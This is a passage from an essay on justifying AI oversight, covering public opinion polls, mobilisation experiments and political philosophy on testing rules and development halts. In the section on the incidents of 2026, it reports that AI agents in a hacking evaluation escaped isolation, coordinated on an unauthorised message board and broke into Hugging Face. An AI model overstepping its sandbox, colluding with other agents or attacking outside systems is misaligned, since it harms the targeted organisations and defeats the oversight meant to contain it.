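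The difference between impatience and doubt matters because a government can reduce doubt. Suppose a rule would cost Ana $50 once and give her protection that she would value at $200 when it arrives in 20 years. Discounted at 3% a year, that protection is worth about $111 to her today. If she thinks the rule has only a 40% chance of surviving that long, the protection is worth about $44 and she opposes the rule. It would be worth $80 if she stopped discounting but kept her doubts, and about $89 if she kept discounting but thought the rule had an 80% chance of surviving.

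Her doubts could easily be reasonable. Canada's consumer carbon charge, for example, ended after six years. A government could reassure her by putting the tests in a statute that is hard to repeal, giving the agency a protected budget or getting the opposition to agree to the rule. But trust may matter less than this suggests. Gilens and colleagues asked people to rate reasons for putting relief ahead of prevention, and the risk that governments would misspend prevention money was not among those they found most persuasive.

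Voters in real politics are also less certain about results than participants were in the tax experiment by Engel and his colleagues, in which people paid for influence mainly to steer the money. Depending on the voting rule, the most popular organisation received all the donations, the top three shared them, or each organisation received a share in proportion to its votes. Participants knew the rule and the ten possible recipients, so they could tell what their influence was for. But a voter who wants fewer AI disasters can't easily tell whether her vote helped to reduce them.

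Engel concludes that outside the laboratory, perceived legitimacy depends largely on trust. He notes that trust is easy to destroy and hard to build, and that transparency can hurt as well as help because it makes occasional mistakes widely known. This problem would be severe for an AI testing agency, because it needs to publish its work so that people can see what it does, and doing so will reveal some of its own errors.

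### What a testing agency could show

The agency can show Ana a test result even when there is no disaster for her to see. Suppose a model gives usable advice on making a pathogen in 30 out of 100 attempts, and in only one out of 100 after the developer fixes it. If the agency publishes these figures without the dangerous details, people can see the improvement and trace it to the test. Most flood-control projects can't offer that much evidence in a dry year, though people still won't know whether anyone would have used the model's advice.

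Counting such cases could mislead people, though. If developers know the agency is strict, they will fix their models before submitting them, and the agency will find fewer faults. It might then look useless when it is most effective. An agency that depends on visible successes also has a reason to exaggerate minor faults.

It couldn't repeat the calculation behind the $15 return either. Healy and Malhotra could compare damage after high and low spending many times because natural disasters caused at least $50,000 of damage in 95% of the county-election periods they studied. Nobody has a comparable record of epidemics caused with the help of AI. For more common harms, such as fraud, an agency could measure losses before and after a rule and give voters a figure.

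The cost of AI testing is also harder to see than a carbon charge on fuel. Ana may not notice her $50, because no bill or receipt shows it. This makes testing politically easier, because people have less to resent and the government doesn't have to win as much gratitude. But the developers know exactly what testing costs them, and they can tell her.

Some prevention is popular because everyone can see it. Healy and Malhotra suspect that airport security, which received large investments after the attacks of September 2001, may get too much attention. A government that wanted credit for AI oversight could make a similar mistake by favoring warning labels on chatbots, which millions of people would see every day, over tests of whether AI systems help with pathogens, which almost nobody would see.

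## What reasons for AI oversight do members of the public accept?

Most voters will never notice an AI testing rule, but researchers can describe one and ask their opinion. The answers show which reasons people find persuasive, not whether those reasons are good. At most, the answers are evidence of whether people see the rule as legitimate, and often they show only what people would like a government to do.

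### Choosing between imaginary rules

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in seven countries, which they describe in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, so that researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. For example, one proposal might aim to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" and have governments write the rules for many countries together, while the other might aim to strengthen innovation and have technology firms write the rules for one country. A computer combined the features at random.

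People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They also leaned slightly towards governments over firms and international rules over national ones, but each of these effects was roughly a quarter as large. The 12 points understate how often people chose safety over innovation when they had to pick between them, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, the figures imply that people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

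Countries differ widely around the average. The last column gives people's average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Preference for safety over innovation | Agreement that AI requires regulation |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 points | 5.5 |
| Germany | 21 points | 5.3 |
| United States | 17 points | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14 points | 5.1 |
| Brazil | 9 points | 5.3 |
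| India | 3 points | 4.8 |
| China | 1 point | 5.6 |

The preferences in India and China are small enough that they could be due to chance. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI needs regulating, but hardly cared whether the rules promoted safety or innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in both countries give more weight to economic growth. If so, appealing to safety may win much less public support for regulation in India than in Britain.

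Trust in government had no measurable effect on whether people thought AI needed regulation. So Carla may want AI regulated even if a good clinic hasn't first won her trust in the government. But people who trusted their government more were keener for it, rather than technology firms, to write the rules, so the clinic could still affect whom she wants in charge.

### Fearing harm and wanting a benefit

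Before each set of choices, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether AI in that area would affect them personally and, if so, whether for better or worse. In all three areas, people who expected to be worse off preferred safety more strongly than those who expected to be better off. Personal relevance therefore seems to be a motive for wanting protection from AI.

People might still accept a rule from which they gained nothing. None of the proposals offered the respondent a personal benefit, and the safety option promised to protect people in general. To test whether people insist on a personal benefit, the researchers would have had to vary what each proposal did for the respondent. The link between expecting harm and wanting safety could also come from a common cause. Someone who thinks police software makes a lot of mistakes will expect it to harm both her and other people.

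Some other results are hard to explain by self-interest. The preference for safety was slightly stronger for warfare (14 points) than for the workplace (12 points), although AI is more likely to affect most people at work than in war. Support for regulation also didn't differ measurably between occupations.

A spring 2024 survey in eleven countries suggests that people consider more than their own jobs when judging rules on workplace AI. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports that demand for strict rules was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. A worker worried only about her own job would have little reason to care whether her employer profited from replacing her. Self-interest more easily explains the effect of new jobs, since she might get one of them.

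Age helps test whether people support oversight for their own benefit, because older people have less to gain from protection against distant dangers. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people aged 65 and over supported regulation more than people under 35, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, after allowing for income, education and several attitudes. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a May poll of 1,002 registered American voters: 88% of those aged 65 and over wanted regulation to put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. However, in a Fox News poll from December 2025, the under-30s were more cautious. The two polls asked different questions, and neither specified when the harm would happen, so older respondents may be worried about immediate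 harms such as fraud.

Other results do fit self-interest. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was about 8.5 points weaker among people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. The first group may expect to benefit from AI. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 60% of Americans with household incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 38% of all adults.

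Even people who are optimistic about AI often want more oversight of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asked Americans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among those who expected AI's impact to be very negative, 83% said too little, as did 43% of the small group who expected it to be very positive.

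### Distant dangers and present ones

Some people who work on bias and misinformation fear that warnings about human extinction will distract the public from the harm AI already does. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats such as discrimination, or about the benefits of AI.

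The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of it without displacing their worry about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses. Participants remained more worried about these present problems than about catastrophe. A minister can therefore discuss catastrophic risks, such as pathogens, without making people lose sight of present harms, such as unfair loan decisions.

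Participants' greater worry about present harms does not show that they care most about harm to themselves, because a present harm can fall on somebody else. Ben may never apply for a loan again and still be angry that software turns down applicants unfairly. Participants may also have thought present harms were more likely, which would be a sensible reason to worry more about them even for someone who cared about everyone equally.

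### What moves people to act

Campaigners need reasons that people will act on, not just accept. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk ranked last in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for this. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. One objection is that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion even though nuclear war is also an existential danger. They reply that people in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is plausible, but it fits the third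 explanation much better than the first, since those memories did not make death easier to think about.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a larger randomised trial, which it had outlined in its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

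Both tests came from groups with a stake in the results. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that include the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and they write as members of the AI safety movement who want the public to join it. Social Change Lab also wanted to learn how to mobilise people. Neither group therefore had an obvious reason to make extinction look like a weak theme. But the result for any theme depends partly on how well its message was written, and the two tests produced different results for messages about jobs.

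Extinction does come last in both. The themes that did best tend to be harms that people can picture and that are already happening. They don't suggest that people respond only to what affects them individually, since environmental damage is about as widely shared as a harm can be, and people without children can still care about what chatbots do to teenagers.

Willingness to act also differs from thinking that a rule is justified. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll of 1,202 American adults, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. Many of these people will never go to a protest about extinction. Conversely, someone may campaign hard against a rule while accepting that Parliament had the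 right to make it. Willingness to act is therefore weak evidence of a rule's legitimacy, though it may decide whether a legislature passes the rule.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigning on everyday harms will create demand for measures against larger ones. This could work if people come to see AI as one subject and want a regulator for all of it. But a parent who joins a campaign about companion chatbots may stop campaigning once the government restricts those chatbots. The reason she accepted, protecting her children from chatbots, doesn't commit her to a view on whether a developer should test if its models provide help with pathogens.

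### Safety and the race with China

Opponents of strict AI rules in the United States often argue that such rules would let China take the lead in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by Swartz's own polling firm, Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. Republicans were less enthusiastic than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

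The firm had got a similar result in March 2025, when it asked about making American companies less competitive globally. But a majority in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. In the Fox News poll from December 2025, about eight in ten respondents chose developing AI carefully, to manage risks to the country, over advancing rapidly "to stay ahead of countries like China".

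These questions are harder to answer than whether people want AI to be safe, because they involve something the country might lose. But safety and a national lead are both shared goods, so someone who chooses between them is already reasoning about what is best for the country. The results therefore suggest that many people accept a collective justification, but they provide little evidence about whether Carla would pay $50 a year of her own money.

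Voters agreed more about the purpose of oversight than about who should be in charge. In the December poll, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. People may therefore share a new regulator's aims and still doubt that it is the right body to pursue them. Stone and Mittelstadt draw this distinction between what power is for and who may exercise it.

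The reason a pollster mentions may also affect the answer. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the wording of five polls, including two from September that both offered four options, from stopping development to speeding it up. CBS News and YouGov simply asked what AI companies should do about the speed of research and development, and 55% of adults wanted them to stop or slow down. Quinnipiac offered stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated" as options, and 77% chose one of them. The polls were a week apart and used different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole 22-point gap. Still, it would make sense for a pause with a stated purpose and an end, such as a testing rule, to be more popular than a pause with neither.

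### Stronger laws in Britain

Surveys also show strong support for oversight in Britain. In the eleven-country survey from 2024, more than four in five British respondents wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, compared with around 60% in Italy and South Korea. *UK Compass*, a 2026 report by the group Diffusion, draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 UK adults. It concludes that the public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation.

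The focus groups suggest that people also want influence over AI. Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." According to *UK AI Compass*, people are wary of letting a few American companies shape Britain's future, but a British company selling the same model wouldn't satisfy them. They want to know who decides and whether the public has a say. This is a demand for input legitimacy, and a government can't meet it just by showing each person how they benefit.

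According to the same report, people who have left the Labour Party are among the most worried about AI. Those who still believe that someone in power can fix things tend to move to the Greens, while those who have given up on the system tend to move to Reform UK. So two voters may accept the same reason for overseeing AI and still disagree about whether any existing institution deserves to do it.

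Some people protect themselves instead by using AI less. In June 2026, the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for King's College London and the research programme RAi UK (2026). *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of them deliberately limited how much AI they used, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. Kate Devlin, who directs the institute at King's that published the report, wants people to be able to choose when AI is used on them and to opt out where it matters.

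An opt-out is a clear individual benefit and works fairly well for privacy, but it doesn't protect people from dangers such as an engineered disease, which they are just as likely to catch whether or not they use AI.

### The incidents of 2026

People don't see the harms that oversight prevents, so their support for it might rise when prevention visibly fails. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 provided a partial test of this. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had intruded on other organisations' systems.

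These events got a lot of attention, and AI executives called for slower development. If people had lacked only a vivid example, their opinions should have changed. Two questions allow a rough comparison.

| | Before July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 71% (May 2026) | 71% (October 2026) |

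The Quinnipiac comparison is the cleaner one because the question stayed the same. Americans had become much gloomier in the year to March (Quinnipiac University, 2026), but the incidents did not make them gloomier still. That may be because the question is about daily life, and a break-in at a technology company changes few people's daily lives. Someone who read about Hugging Face could conclude that AI is more dangerous to the world than they had thought without seeing any greater danger to themselves.

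YouGov's question is closer to the point, but the comparison is weaker because the May poll that YouGov (2026) describes, which asked a similar question, covered all adults, while the October poll covered registered voters. Other pollsters' figures don't help much, because they differ from each other by more than any change over time that one could hope to detect. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, and the Associated Press and NORC found 64% in late September. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll from the same month in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

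None of these comparisons measures support for oversight itself. Two months before the incidents, Fox News found 80% support for putting the public interest first. After the incidents, Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards. The questions are too different for these figures to show whether support rose, and it was already so high that it had little room to rise.

The overall level of worry in YouGov's polls held steady, but who is worried may have changed. The table compares its poll from the end of May with the one from October.

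| Say AI is advancing too quickly | 29 May–1 June | 2–5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% | 82% |
| Independents | 59% | 74% |
| Republicans | 66% | 59% |

Part of this could come from the change in sample, and the drop among Republicans is small enough to be noise. But the parties also took sides in those months. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September, and Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats had begun attacking his resistance to regulation ahead of the midterm elections. Canadians' views of their carbon rebate followed party loyalty in much the same way.

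If the gap is real, the incidents may have mattered less than what politicians said about them. A Republican who worried about AI in May could have read about the same break-in as a Democrat did and concluded that his party opposed new rules. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have had to ask the same people the same question in early July, in August once they knew about Hugging Face, and again after the president spoke.

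## What can justify oversight where individual benefit cannot?

A testing rule aimed at a hidden flaw that will surface in a century costs Carla $50 a year and gives her nothing back. If she ought to pay anyway, the reason must be something other than her own gain. Political philosophers offer four serious possibilities: citizens may have decided on the rule together, a government may have to keep people safe before it can claim any right to rule, it may be wrong for anyone to live under a developer's unchecked power, or people alive today may hold their institutions in trust for later citizens. These theories are not about AI, so applying them to the testing rule is an inference.

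### An equal say

Ana and Elena disagree about whether frontier AI is dangerous, and neither can prove her case to the other. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that because people need common rules but disagree about justice and the common good, a society should treat its members as equals in a way that each can see. He calls this principle public equality. If the government imposed Ana's view, Elena would have no sign that her judgement counted for as much as Ana's. If both have an equal say, Elena can see that her judgement counted equally even when she loses. On this account, the vote binds her even if she gains nothing from the tests.

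The same principle limits what a majority may do. A legislature's decision has no authority if it clearly violates the core of people's democratic or liberal rights, even when the violation is small. Christiano's example is a law that stops one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. So Parliament can make Elena pay for the tests, but it can't forbid her from calling the danger science fiction. Parliament also loses its authority if a sizeable group almost never gets its way. Christiano would give such a group partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation.

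The philosopher C. L. Ten worried that this makes democracy's authority depend on good results after all. Christiano replies that a majority can commit even major injustices and keep its authority, as long as it doesn't publicly treat some people as inferiors. Where a majority threatens people's rights, he sees little reason to expect better from a smaller group with more power.

People who have no vote are a harder problem. Christiano thinks equal votes are fair where people have roughly equal stakes, as most residents of a modern state do because they share its laws, schools and public services. Frontier AI gives foreigners a large stake too. He accepts that Canadians and Europeans ought to have some say in what happens in the United States, and for now he would have their governments negotiate it for them. That could work for a treaty on testing, provided the governments represent their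 people and the strong ones don't exploit the weak. But Felix, who will be born a century from now, has no government to represent him.

The value of an equal say also doesn't determine how legislators should vote. A decision to abolish the tests would bind Ana just as a decision to keep them binds Elena, so anyone who wants oversight still needs to give the legislature a reason for it.

### Safety as a condition of the right to rule

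An obvious reason for oversight is to protect people from catastrophe. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Mittiga (2021) makes this protection a condition of any right to rule. He says a government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, which includes securing food and shelter and preventing avoidable disasters. It also has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways that people can accept. What people accept has changed over time, from royal descent to elections and rights. But safety comes first, because people can't hold elections or enjoy rights in a country that has collapsed.

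Mittiga adds that the protection has to last. A peaceful government already lacks foundational legitimacy if it is so exposed that a future threat could plausibly overwhelm it. If engineered epidemics are a threat of that kind, the state has to act against them, and it doesn't first need to show that Carla's share of the protection is worth $50.

His view of emergencies is more controversial. When safety conflicts with democratic procedures or individual rights, Mittiga gives safety priority. He suggests that climate change might justify censoring disinformation, barring people with ties to polluting industries from office, or overturning referendums that rejected carbon taxes. He means this as a warning and wants governments to act early so that they never face that choice. But a minister could still use his argument to justify silencing Elena.

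Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, warn that trading democratic government for authoritarian control would be a grave mistake. On the People Power Politics Podcast, Lazar argued that emergency power is justified only if nothing else could do the job and it has a plausible chance of succeeding. In her view, emergency power over climate policy meets neither condition. One country that gave up democracy would barely affect a global problem, and democracies are able to deal with it but unwilling to act, or to act fast enough. She also thinks that authoritarian governments give people reasons to hide or falsify information. That would severely undermine AI oversight, which depends on testers reporting unwelcome results.

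Mittiga had already accepted most of these limits. He requires emergency measures to be necessary, to have a reasonable chance of success and to go no further than the crisis demands. He also mentions the Roman Senate, which regularly reviewed a dictator's powers before renewing them. In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), he disagrees with Lazar and Wallace mainly about what counts as an emergency. They think climate change is urgent but neither sudden nor temporary, so "there is time to make laws". He asks them to imagine an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century unless countries start decades of work now. That danger isn't sudden either, but he thinks it is plainly an emergency. He also denies that anyone has good evidence either way on Lazar and Wallace's claim that democracies handle climate change better than authoritarian states.

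The asteroid is a convincing example of a slow emergency, but it doesn't show that officials may bypass the legislature, because decades of warning also give Parliament time to pass a law. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Astronomers can calculate an orbit, whereas specialists disagree widely about the risk from AI. Deflecting an asteroid also doesn't deprive a country of medical treatments, as AI oversight might.

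### Living at a developer's mercy

Suppose a developer has careful managers, has never released a dangerous model and has harmed nobody. The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why something could still be wrong. He thinks a slave with a kindly master is unfree, because only the master's goodwill stops him from interfering. Pettit calls this domination and defines freedom as its absence. A developer that decides alone when its models are safe enough has a somewhat similar power over everyone those models could kill. Voluntary tests don't remove that power, since the firm can drop them whenever it likes, but a law the firm can't set aside would limit that power.

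This reason for oversight requires that the developer be able to do serious harm, but we don't need to estimate how likely the harm is. It also covers some of the structural harms. If all twenty employers buy the same hiring software, Grace is at the mercy of the company that makes it, even in years when it treats her well. The protection is hard to divide into individual shares, because a developer can't give up its power over Ana while keeping the same power over Ben.

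Critics object that the theory makes almost everyone a master, since any driver could run Ben over. They argue that nobody is free if the mere ability to do harm counts as domination, and that counting only likely harm makes the theory another way of talking about risk. Pettit can answer that the law already checks drivers, who need a licence and may go to prison if they kill someone recklessly. But an agency with the power to block any model could dominate people too. Pettit's remedy, on which Abiri draws, is to give people institutions where they can contest what officials do and get mistakes corrected. If nobody could appeal against the agency's decisions, it would hold unchecked power, as the developer does.

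The theory is less useful for the distant future. If a flaw that nobody knew about brings down the power grid in a hundred years, no developer will have held Felix in its power. Everyone alive today does, in a sense, dominate everyone who comes later, but the people who come later can't act as a check on them.

### Institutions held in trust

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that democracies favour the present because only living people vote and politicians answer to them. He proposes that citizens act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens will still have competent control over their collective decisions. He sees limited value in appointing someone to represent future people's wishes, since we don't know what those wishes will be.

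Such a trustee doesn't have to guess what Felix will want. The proposal also avoids part of the non-identity problem, because the duty is to keep a people able to govern itself, whoever its members are. Carla's $50 is then like money spent on a courthouse that will outlast her.

For AI, trusteeship is mainly a reason to avoid choices that later citizens couldn't undo. If every ministry ran on one company's models and no officials remembered how to do the work, the next generation could still vote, but their votes would decide much less. That would be a harm even if everyone had grown richer, as in the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Requiring ministries to keep trained staff and a working alternative would help prevent it. Mittiga thinks people are already starting to judge governments by how well they look after future generations, and he points to Wales, which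 has a commissioner for this purpose.

The hardest problem is that a trustee can abuse the trust. Felix can't dismiss an official who claims to speak for him, so the official could defend almost anything in his name. Thompson's version limits the damage because it protects future people's ability to choose and leaves the choices to them. Parliament can also keep the power to overrule the trustee, but then future people depend on the voters whose bias Thompson wanted to correct. No arrangement removes that bias completely without giving somebody power over the voters.

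Extinction is also a problem for trusteeship, because it would leave no later citizens to lose their self-government. A defender of trusteeship could reply that letting a people die out is the worst way a trustee can fail them. That may be right, but the reply depends on the people's survival being valuable in itself, whether or not anyone is deprived of it.

### The case for counting benefits

A minister who stops claiming that everyone benefits may be tempted to ignore benefits altogether. Shortly before the EU's AI Act came into force, Prainsack and Forgó criticised lawmakers in *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk* for sorting AI systems by risk without asking how much good they do. They thought this might block a system whose value to the public far exceeds its dangers. The sorting can also be arbitrary. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk whatever doctors use it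 for, while a smartwatch that poses the same risk can avoid the extra duties because it is classed as a lifestyle gadget. Prainsack and Forgó would instead assess public value, which is high when the public clearly benefits and nobody faces more than a minimal risk of substantial and undue harm.

They don't oppose regulation. They deny that rules in themselves stifle innovation, and note that some innovation makes money without solving any social problem. They also want support for people harmed by AI who can't prove who was responsible. They want regulators to consider which groups benefit and which lose as a result, but they don't require that every citizen benefit. For the testing rule, this means that even if the government has a good reason to make Carla bear the burden, it must still count what she loses, including any treatment she misses because of a delay.

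AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* objects to reasons that lie too far in the future. Multiplying even a 1% chance of affecting all future generations by the number of people in them gives a result that outweighs any harm to people alive now, including violations of their rights. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaigning group, calls this false precision, because the probabilities are experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented. It also suspects that a focus on the distant future suits AI companies, which can look responsible by funding research on superintelligence while avoiding questions about the harm they already do.

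AlgorithmWatch accepts that the long-term risks matter, and argues that human rights violations could add to them by eroding democracy, which would make it harder for people to coordinate against existential threats. It considers this path to collapse about as plausible as one that begins with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, but it doesn't estimate the likelihood of either.

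Its criticism of the arithmetic most weakens the argument of a trustee who cites trillions of future lives. It weakens the case for testing less, because Shulman and Thornley got a positive result by counting only Americans alive today, though they too had to rely on rough estimates of the risk. Companies also have less reason to welcome a binding test than a research grant, since failing the test would keep their product off the market.

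### Rules that serve both the present and the future

The minister might avoid choosing between present and future harms by looking for rules that reduce both. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that many rules do. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, can show whether it produces abusive text, and also how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Screening models before release can catch several kinds of danger. Liability for accidents with self-driving cars encourages careful testing more generally. Once a law exists, legislators can amend it to deal with new threats more easily than they could write a new one.

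This is a good argument for starting to test. If people's worry about loan decisions has already given the agency a laboratory, trained staff and the right to examine unreleased models, it can add a pathogen test fairly cheaply, and Carla gets some protection now. But Tokson and colleagues call many of these measures "first steps", and the later steps overlap less. Suppose the agency has 100 working days to test each model. It spends the first 20 learning how the model behaves and how easily its safeguards fail, which helps with every kind of harm. Someone then has to decide how to divide the remaining 80 between biased loan decisions and pathogens.

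AlgorithmWatch thinks that near-term and long-term work stop complementing each other when people treat extinction as a categorically more important problem. In this example, someone who held that view would always give all 80 days to catastrophic risks. Liability covers only some harms, because a company can compensate the victim of a car crash but not a country that has lost half its population.

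A rule that holds back something useful can serve one of the two aims without serving the other at all. If a developer could remove the bias from its loan software in a month, borrowers would gain nothing from a ten-year halt on new frontier models. Supporters would have to justify the rest of the halt by pointing to some other danger.

### Designs that combine the two kinds of reason

The EU's AI Act includes both a personal right to an explanation and duties to reduce systemic risk, but a better design would connect them. Suppose 300 people ask why the same hiring software rejected them. Each gets an explanation, and the 300th request obliges the regulator to find out how much of the labour market depends on that software. Grace would be using the law for her own purposes, but she would also help uncover a harm for which nobody has a claim. Abiri similarly recommends a public register of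 appeals that records their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules. This approach can't do much about pathogens, because people wouldn't file complaints before an epidemic happened.

For dangers like that, the country needs an agency that can resist both developers and ministers who want a popular product on sale before an election. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has set out conditions under which a democracy may give such an agency power. Legislators should decide its purpose and give it an objective that outsiders can monitor. They should make the big choices about values and about who gains and loses themselves.

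A central bank with an inflation target fits these conditions fairly well. AI safety has no single measure like inflation, but Parliament could set a standard for each danger. For example, it might bar developers from releasing a model that gives a novice usable help with a pathogen in more than 1 of 100 attempts. The agency would design the attempts and count the successes. Parliament should decide whether the limit is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, because that is a question about how much danger people should live with.

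Members of Parliament may answer it badly if they are thinking about the next election. Mittiga wants citizens' assemblies to have legal authority over climate policy, ideally with members chosen by lot. An assembly of 150 people could study the evidence for weeks without worrying about re-election. But it would give each of 10 million adults only about a 1 in 67,000 chance of taking part, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's idea of an equal say. Abiri suggests a way to keep both the deliberation and the equal say. An assembly makes a proposal, and the responsible institution has to adopt it or justify its refusal.

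A review date lets a country correct its mistakes, but much depends on what happens if legislators do nothing. The testing rule could stay in force after each review unless they repeal it, because losing it through neglect might be dangerous and keeping it is a small burden. A ban on new models should lapse unless they renew it, so that its supporters have to make their case again.

Payments can make up for individual losses. If one adult in twenty loses $40 a year, as Carla does, compensating all 500,000 of them would cost $20 million a year, or about $2 for each of the other adults. Paying $40 to everyone over 85 would reach many of those who lose money without requiring anyone to prove a loss. Compensation would answer Carla's complaint that the rule makes her poorer, but it wouldn't give the state a right to rule her, and Canada's experience with carbon rebates suggests that it might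 not win much support.

### Judging the procedure

Abiri offers three principles for designing rules that people can recognise as rightful. One is integration, which means that the rules come from institutions people already accept as entitled to make them. A testing law passed by Parliament meets this standard, but tests that developers write for themselves do not.

Familiarity means that ordinary people can find the rules, understand what they do, and foresee their results well enough to act. The agency could publish a short rulebook in plain language that gives the pass mark for each test and records every change and the reasons for it.

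Contestation means people can challenge a decision and get a prompt, impartial review, with an explanation and a real remedy. If the agency fails Daniel's model, he should be able to appeal to a tribunal that can see all the test records. Abiri thinks silence from the authorities should not count as a refusal. That rule is sensible for a loan application, but it would be reckless to release a model that might help someone make a pathogen just because the tribunal missed a deadline. It would be better to hold the model back and have the state pay Daniel's firm for the extra delay.

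The procedure must also work for people who think the agency is too lenient. A developer has lawyers and a strong reason to challenge every refusal, but when the agency wrongly passes a model, the people in danger may not know it. Abiri proposes letting people petition to change the rules and requiring officials to respond. Ana could use such a petition to argue that a test is too easy.

Meeting these standards would mostly improve perceived legitimacy. Abiri cites research in China that found that giving a policy legal form made it seem more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair procedure, such as giving people a voice, had a larger effect. So an agency might satisfy all of Abiri's principles and win public confidence while running tests that detect nothing.

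### Testing, delaying a release and halting development

Compulsory testing is a fairly small burden for anyone. Adults pay $50 a year, developers do some extra work, and models that pass go on sale. So Pettit's reason and an ordinary vote in Parliament are enough to justify it. A private firm should not be the only judge of a danger to everyone else, whether the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. This reason would fail only if nobody had credible evidence that frontier models could do serious harm, or if the tests couldn't detect that danger.

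Suppose a model fails its tests and the agency wants to delay its release by six months. The developer has already submitted to inspectors who can stop it, so the reason for the delay is basic safety rather than the developer's unchecked power. But suppose the model would have helped doctors save 200 lives in those six months. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to cut the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by 0.2 percentage points. The agency therefore needs evidence about this particular model, and should be able to show that the danger is large enough and that the developer has a reasonable chance of fixing the fault in time. On these figures, the delay could even benefit most people individually. It wouldn't benefit a patient who already knows she needs the treatment it would postpone, and she has the strongest complaint against it.

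A ten-year halt on all new frontier models would need a much stronger justification. At the same rate, it would lead to 4,000 deaths, so it would have to cut the chance of the epidemic by 4 percentage points to save as many lives. It would also stop models that nobody has tested, including safe ones, so one model's failure can't justify it. Lazar's warning about countries that act alone fully applies here too. Suppose a national halt removes all the danger from the country's own developers, but they account for only a tenth of the total. The chance of the epidemic from all developers over the decade would then have to be 40% for the halt to save as many lives as it lost. If a treaty stopped every developer in the world, 4% would be enough.

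Basic safety can therefore support a long halt only if enough other countries join in and weaker measures would fail, perhaps because the tests can't detect the danger. Trusteeship strengthens the case when later citizens could never undo the harm. Parliament can end a halt, but it can't reverse an extinction, and it might be unable to take back control of a state that nobody knows how to run without AI. The halt also does irreversible harm, because some patients will die waiting. Trustees can claim so much on behalf of people who can't contradict them that they should have to show strong evidence of the danger before asking living people to bear that harm.

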